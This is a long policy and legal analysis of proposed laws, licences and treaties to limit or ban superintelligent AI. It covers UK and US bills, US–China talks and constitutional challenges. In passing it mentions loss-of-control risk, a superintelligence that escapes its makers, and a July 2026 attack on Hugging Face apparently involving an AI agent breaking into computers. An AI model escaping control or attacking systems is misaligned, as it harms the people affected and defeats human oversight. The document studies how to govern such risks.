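A company could also move work abroad to try to avoid the law. Under the British draft, work counts as taking place in Britain if a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there. If a London team designs a model, writes the code and chooses the data, then trains the model on rented chips in Norway, the London work is probably substantial, so the company could still commit an offence. If the researchers moved to Oslo and only an accountant stayed in London, the company probably could not be liable under this test.

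The cases in between are unclear because the draft does not define "substantial". A company might do 15% of its training in Britain, or its London directors might approve the budget and technical goals while everyone else worked abroad. The draft lets a court consider funding and approval decisions, but only when deciding whether someone directed activities in Britain. It does not extend the offence to a British director who runs an entirely foreign project, although approving each stage in London might count as an organisational step. Adding one sentence to the draft could extend it to directors based in Britain, wherever the chips are.

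Arresting people abroad would be harder still. Britain and the United States normally extradite a suspect only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. If Britain alone banned superintelligence, an executive in California would face little risk of arrest until they travelled. The European Union has less of this difficulty because it ties its duties to market access, which most large companies want to keep.

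President Trump has said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wants to keep the industry at home, but a ban would also make an American licensing law easier to enforce. Congress has little information about how much AI work is already moving abroad. The AI Sovereignty Act, a 2025 bill summarised on congress.wiki, would give the Commerce Department 240 days to find out how much.

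### The objection that China would win

Opponents of strict national laws argue that such laws would let China take the lead. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters in November, using his administration's term for AI (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Baker and colleagues quote a similar worry from Congress, that aggressive rules would mean "ceding ground to China", and report that Chinese officials have retreated from stricter proposals amid a debate about the danger of falling behind.

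Some campaigners for a ban accept part of this argument. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a purely domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament", because companies could build elsewhere and Chinese firms such as Alibaba openly want to build superintelligence. Critics could make a similar objection to a domestic ban on superintelligence itself, so ControlAI's British bill also requires ministers to seek a treaty. Sobel acknowledges that the bill alone may not produce one.

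The strength of the objection depends on the law. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and each new generation of models has to wait 60 days for a licence. If companies could do nothing useful in the meantime, the lead would disappear after four or five generations. In practice they could prepare the next run while they waited, so the loss would be smaller. Trump told Fox News that America leads "by a lot", and a country with a large lead can delay somewhat without losing it. A permanent ban is different, because a rival that keeps working will eventually overtake a country that has stopped, however large its lead.

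Supporters of a ban reply that winning is worthless if nobody can control the result. An American superintelligence that escaped its makers would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. This is a good answer to the claim that America must build superintelligence first, but it does not show that stopping alone would help. Baker and colleagues observe that for some global risks, a country that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage and does little to reduce the danger. The argument therefore supports an agreement with China much more strongly than a ban in one country.

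National laws could make such an agreement easier to reach. A government that already tracks its chips and inspects its own developers has something to offer a rival and knows roughly what to demand in return. Export controls can also slow competitors during the talks, though they encourage China to make more of its own chips. Britain does not hold the overall lead in AI, so it could not lose that lead by acting alone, but it would probably lose researchers and companies such as Google DeepMind.

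### Two draft agreements

The earlier of the two drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), was written two years before ControlAI's licensing brief. It would ban all civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit, because better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous system needs. A future international agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

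One H100 at 40% of peak speed would reach the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, at a cost of about $1,400. The ban above 10^24 FLOP also covers possession and use, so everyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 405B would have to delete it. The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training in 16-bit or smaller formats, so a company could argue that most of its operations did not count.

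The draft would have governments report where their large groups of chips are and test their plans for stopping a run just before or after it crossed the limit. It leaves inspections by independent evaluators and the agency itself to later negotiations. Governments would also report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

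The second draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of training until development could continue without catastrophic risk, while keeping today's safe AI applications available. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments do not trust each other.

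MIRI's draft would also restrict dangerous AI research, which addresses a weakness in the compute cap. If researchers keep finding better algorithms, any fixed limit will eventually allow dangerous systems, and annual reviews can adjust the limit only after the algorithms have improved. But research is much harder to police than training, because a few people working on theory use no detectable electricity and early experiments may need only a handful of chips. Inspectors would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence, the layers of detection whose effectiveness is least certain. The restriction might work against large, organised projects, but probably not against every small group.

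Both drafts come from campaigners, and no government has adopted either. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is another text against superintelligence. It says that its writers are not experts in international law and offers its clauses as examples.

### The US–China talks of late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less so far. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

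Neither statement explains what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. That would cover incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

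Before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent said the dialogue should also let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent then announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this.

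On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would be or when they would apply. KJZZ called the announcement a new move for a president who had opposed regulation. Trump also told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A limit on training would probably do that, since investors are paying for larger models.

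Nothing the United States and China have announced so far limits compute or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought after September that the two countries might already be close to the most they could agree on.

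Even the incident channel depends on domestic law. Triolo points out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on when to pass warnings on. The United States has no national law requiring such reports, and the ones California requires go to the state.

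## Whether courts would uphold licences, inspections and bans

No court appears to have ruled on a law that requires a licence to train an AI model, so any claim that such a law is plainly constitutional or unconstitutional is a prediction. But American courts have settled many of the rules they would apply to one. Under those rules, most of the legal weaknesses in these bills would probably lead a court to strike down only a clause or two. The main exceptions are free speech, which could defeat an outright ban, and federal pre-emption, which could invalidate an entire state law. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

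Even those who successfully challenge a law in American courts often win less than they asked for. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back two challenges to state social media laws because nobody had worked out the full range of the laws' applications. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, reads the decision as a rebuke to companies that challenge a whole law. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), judges must also generally limit their orders to the people who sued. In September 2026, a federal judge found that Montana's law on AI deepfakes in elections probably violated the First Amendment, but she protected only the political committee that had sued and its treasurer, according to Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. If xAI won a similar order against a training licence, it could be exempt while OpenAI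 still had to apply.

### Whether training and weights are speech

Challengers usually cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* first. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program, and the State Department refused to let him share the program or his paper about it, as Lawfare recounts. In 1999 two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They also held that the export licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The panel did not extend its ruling to object code, the version that only machines normally read. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never happened, so the opinion binds no court.

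The Second Circuit's decision in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) binds federal trial courts in New York. The judges accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that model weights resemble object code, since they are numbers that instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn an idea. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. Scher works at MIRI, which wants to limit AI development, but the distinction seems sound.

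Training looks even less like speech than publishing weights does, because a training run is arithmetic in a data centre with no audience. A challenger could reply that the government may not suppress speech by controlling what speakers need to produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink newspapers used, even though ink itself is not speech. The government's best answer is that the tax singled out the press, whereas a compute threshold applies to chatbots and protein models alike.

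Challengers can also base a First Amendment claim on the trained model's output. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that choosing training data and guardrails is a form of editorial control. On that view, an official who supervises the removal of an ability is overriding a publisher's editorial choices. But the Supreme Court in *Moody* left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and the same question may be open for chatbots that answer prompts.

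Courts have so far decided little about whether AI output is protected speech. In a Florida decision of May 2025, the judge wrote that she was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported the decision under a heading that AI output is not protected, a broader claim than the judge made.

A Minnesota law is closer to a ban on an AI ability. It forbids developers to let users create realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued in July 2026. The trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit blocked the law during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's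 AI "nudification" ban*). A court may therefore suspend a popular ban for months, but the order doesn't show what the judges think of the free speech argument.

### Licences as prior restraints

If a court decided that speech was at stake, it would next ask whether the law depends on content. A law that does not depend on content faces intermediate scrutiny, so the government must show an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. A law that targets particular content faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrow tailoring, and most such laws fail. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP does not depend on content, but a rule against models that explain how to build a bioweapon probably does, because officials have to read the models' answers to apply it.

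The government can still win under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, even though the government had not proved that either group in the case was about to attack. Mark and Scher conclude that a future harm can justify a restriction on speech, though they expect judges to find the risk of bioweapons more convincing than the risk of loss of control. The government could cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a real but fairly mild example of loss of control.

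The Sanders–Casar pause would be the most likely to fail strict scrutiny, because it stops every run above 10^25 FLOP, including harmless ones. A court could strike down the whole pause. A licence is easier to defend because it lets safe projects go ahead.

Whether courts would uphold a licence also depends on the procedure for granting it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of justifying a refusal, with prompt review by a court. Permits that don't depend on content need fewer safeguards, mainly clear standards and access to a court, as the Court held in 2002 about permits for events in Chicago's parks. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft has a 60-day limit and appeals, but it makes the applicant show that its model is safe and lets officials score the applicant's reputation, a kind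 of discretion that courts distrust. Congress could fix these faults by redrafting.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts should uphold laws like SB 1047, which is probably right for rules based on compute and precautions. Bans on publishing research are much harder to defend. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a trial judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. An American statute that carried out MIRI's proposed limits on algorithm research would have little more than the 1979 ruling to support it, and a court might well strike it down entirely.

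### Terms too vague for a prison sentence

A criminal law must give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for crimes carrying a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and then guess how dangerous it was. A defendant charged under S. 5493 would argue that "could lead to" superintelligence requires an even less reliable guess, because nobody has built such a system.

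The government could answer that the jury would be judging a real model with measured abilities, and the Court in *Johnson* said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. The recklessness requirement also helps the government, since it protects people who had no reason to see the danger. A court can also save a vague law by narrowing it, perhaps to the six characteristics that S. 5493 lists. The government would therefore probably lose the catch-all phrase, but the compute threshold would survive because 10^25 is a specific number.

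### Letting an official set the threshold

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for breaking this rule since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025. *Touby v. United States* (1991) is especially useful to the government because the Court unanimously upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add new drugs to the banned list, which made it a crime to manufacture them. A Secretary who lowers a compute threshold would be doing something similar. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill avoids the problem by requiring Congress to approve any new definition.

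*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But the Court said Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and judges then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Drafters should therefore write "the Secretary shall set the threshold" and list the factors, rather than leave the Secretary to interpret a word like "frontier". The Center's 2024 draft is riskier because it would require courts to uphold a stricter definition unless there is clear and convincing evidence against it. *Loper Bright* interpreted a statute that Congress can amend, so it is unclear whether Congress may order judges to defer that much.

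A president who tries to license AI without a new law has a weaker legal case. Courts expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules for AI would need new legislation. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show the difficulty of relying on existing law. Lawfare points out that customers use the models over the internet while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on the weights would not affect ordinary users. To block those users, officials would have to treat access to the running model as an export, which is a more doubtful reading of the law.

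### Inspections without a warrant

Officials normally need a warrant to search business premises. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows warrantless inspections of "closely regulated" industries if the government has a substantial interest, surprise inspections are necessary, and a statute limits the inspectors' discretion. An AI company would rely on *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Court said it had recognised only four such industries (alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. The government could argue that frontier AI is as dangerous as firearms, but it has no long history of regulating AI.

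In *Patel*, police could demand a hotel's guest register and arrest an owner who refused. The Court struck down the rule because the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before complying. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has much the same fault, since a developer could face a fine of $1 million a day while it disputes a request for its weights. Congress could correct this by suspending the fine until a judge has ruled. For surprise visits, inspectors can use an administrative warrant, which a judge may issue under a neutral inspection plan without evidence against the particular company. These problems with inspections would not invalidate a whole statute.

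### Trade secrets and compelled reports

The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and trade secrets can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the government secret test data to sell its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data the government had promised to keep confidential would be a taking. The government could lawfully disclose data that Monsanto submitted later, when the company knew it might be published.

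An AI law could give the same warning. A developer would object that training on its own chips is not a privilege the government grants. In 2015 the Court said something similar about selling raisins, but it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a frontier model is arguably closer to the pesticides. If a court found a taking, the usual remedy would be money, so the law would survive, but compensation for leaked weights could run to billions of dollars. A strict confidentiality clause would be much cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI calls such protections a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of these claims.

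The leading AI case is *xAI v. Bonta*, over a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI says the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague, because it is unclear whether describing a dataset as "the Internet" would comply (PPC Land, *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*). The trial judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*). The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November 2026 (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November.

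Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, but blocked rules on reporting climate risk and emissions by suppliers and customers (National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*). By analogy, a state can probably make a developer report its training compute and its security breaches. A court is more likely to block a duty to publish views on how strangers might misuse a model, and California's SB 53 comes close to that by making developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The Ninth Circuit left a lower court to decide whether the rest of the emissions law could remain in force without the blocked part, and a court could do the same with SB 53.

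### Dissolving a company that a state chartered

States create most American companies, so a company facing the "corporate death penalty" that Sanders and Casar propose could argue that Congress has no power to end its existence. The best precedent for the company is a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not let savings associations swap their state charters for federal ones against the state's wishes. But the government has the stronger argument, because in 1904 the Court rejected a railway company's claim that its New Jersey charter protected it from federal antitrust law, and the racketeering statute already lets federal judges dissolve an enterprise. Congress could have a federal court wind up the company, though it could not order Delaware's officials to cancel a charter.

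Proportionality is a more serious problem. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 in cash that a man had failed to report taking abroad, because the forfeiture was grossly disproportionate to the offence. It is unsettled whether that rule protects companies or covers dissolution. But a judge would be reluctant to close a company for miscalculating its FLOP, and the drafters could avoid the dispute by making dissolution optional.

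### Federal pre-emption and the commerce clause

A state law has no effect if it conflicts with a valid federal law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Such a federal law would be the simplest way to invalidate a state's licence requirement for AI training entirely. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Trahan's planned revision of the main House bill would leave stricter state laws in place.

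The executive branch has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's are pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission lacks this power, according to Broadband Breakfast. EPIC is probably right, since the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an agency can override state law only if Congress has given it the power to do so. Colorado replaced its law before any judge had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, so no court settled the point there.

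Courts also read the commerce clause as a limit on state laws that burden trade between states. In the leading case, *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight pens, even though nearly all the pigs were outside California. A state could therefore probably set conditions for models offered to its residents. A California law requiring a licence for a training run in Texas would be much harder to defend if no Californian could use the model. A court could block that use of the law and leave the rest in force.

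### Britain and the European Convention on Human Rights

The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to read legislation in line with the European Convention on Human Rights where they can. If they can't, they may declare an Act incompatible, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. Courts can, however, quash a minister's regulations and orders. Sobel's bill relies heavily on regulations for its precursors and precautions, so a challenge to those regulations could do the most damage.

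Article 7 of the Convention requires criminal law to be reasonably certain. A developer would challenge as too vague the word "circumvent" in the definition of superintelligence and the undefined phrase "material improvement" in a precursor skill. The government would cite *Cantoni v. France* (1996), in which a supermarket manager convicted of unlawfully selling medicines complained that the definition of a medicine was vague. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his case, partly because a professional can take legal advice. A frontier developer can afford legal advice, but even a good lawyer could not say today which models might defeat the British state. Clear regulations with test scores would largely solve this problem.

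The bill also makes employees prove their innocence in some respects, which conflicts with the presumption of innocence in Article 6 unless the burden is reasonable. In 2004 the House of Lords ruled on a similar defence to a terrorism offence with a ten-year maximum sentence. By three to two, the judges interpreted the defence as requiring a defendant only to raise some evidence for it, after which the prosecution had to disprove it. A court would probably interpret the bill the same way for an engineer facing a life sentence.

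The main authority on warrantless inspections is *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), in which inspectors entered construction companies' offices and took documents without a judge's approval. The European Court found a breach of Article 8, which protects private life and, to some extent, business premises. In later cases it has accepted a thorough court review after the inspection in place of prior approval. The bill also lets inspectors demand explanations, but under *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996) prosecutors generally could not use compelled answers to convict the person who gave them.

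The Convention protects companies' property too, though states may restrict its use in the public interest. In 2000 the European Court rejected a complaint from a firm that had lost business when Britain banned handguns, so a ban on superintelligence would probably survive a similar claim. In *G.I.E.M. v. Italy* (2018), however, the Court ruled against Italy for confiscating land from companies that had not been parties to the criminal trials, so the bill needs to give innocent owners, such as cloud companies, a hearing before their chips are destroyed.

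Publishing weights might count as expression under Article 10, but no court seems to have decided this, and the article allows proportionate limits for national security. A suspension notice with no end date would be easier to challenge than the ban. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court quashed a Treasury order that barred an Iranian bank from London's financial markets. The court found that the order was disproportionate and that the bank had no chance to respond before it took effect.
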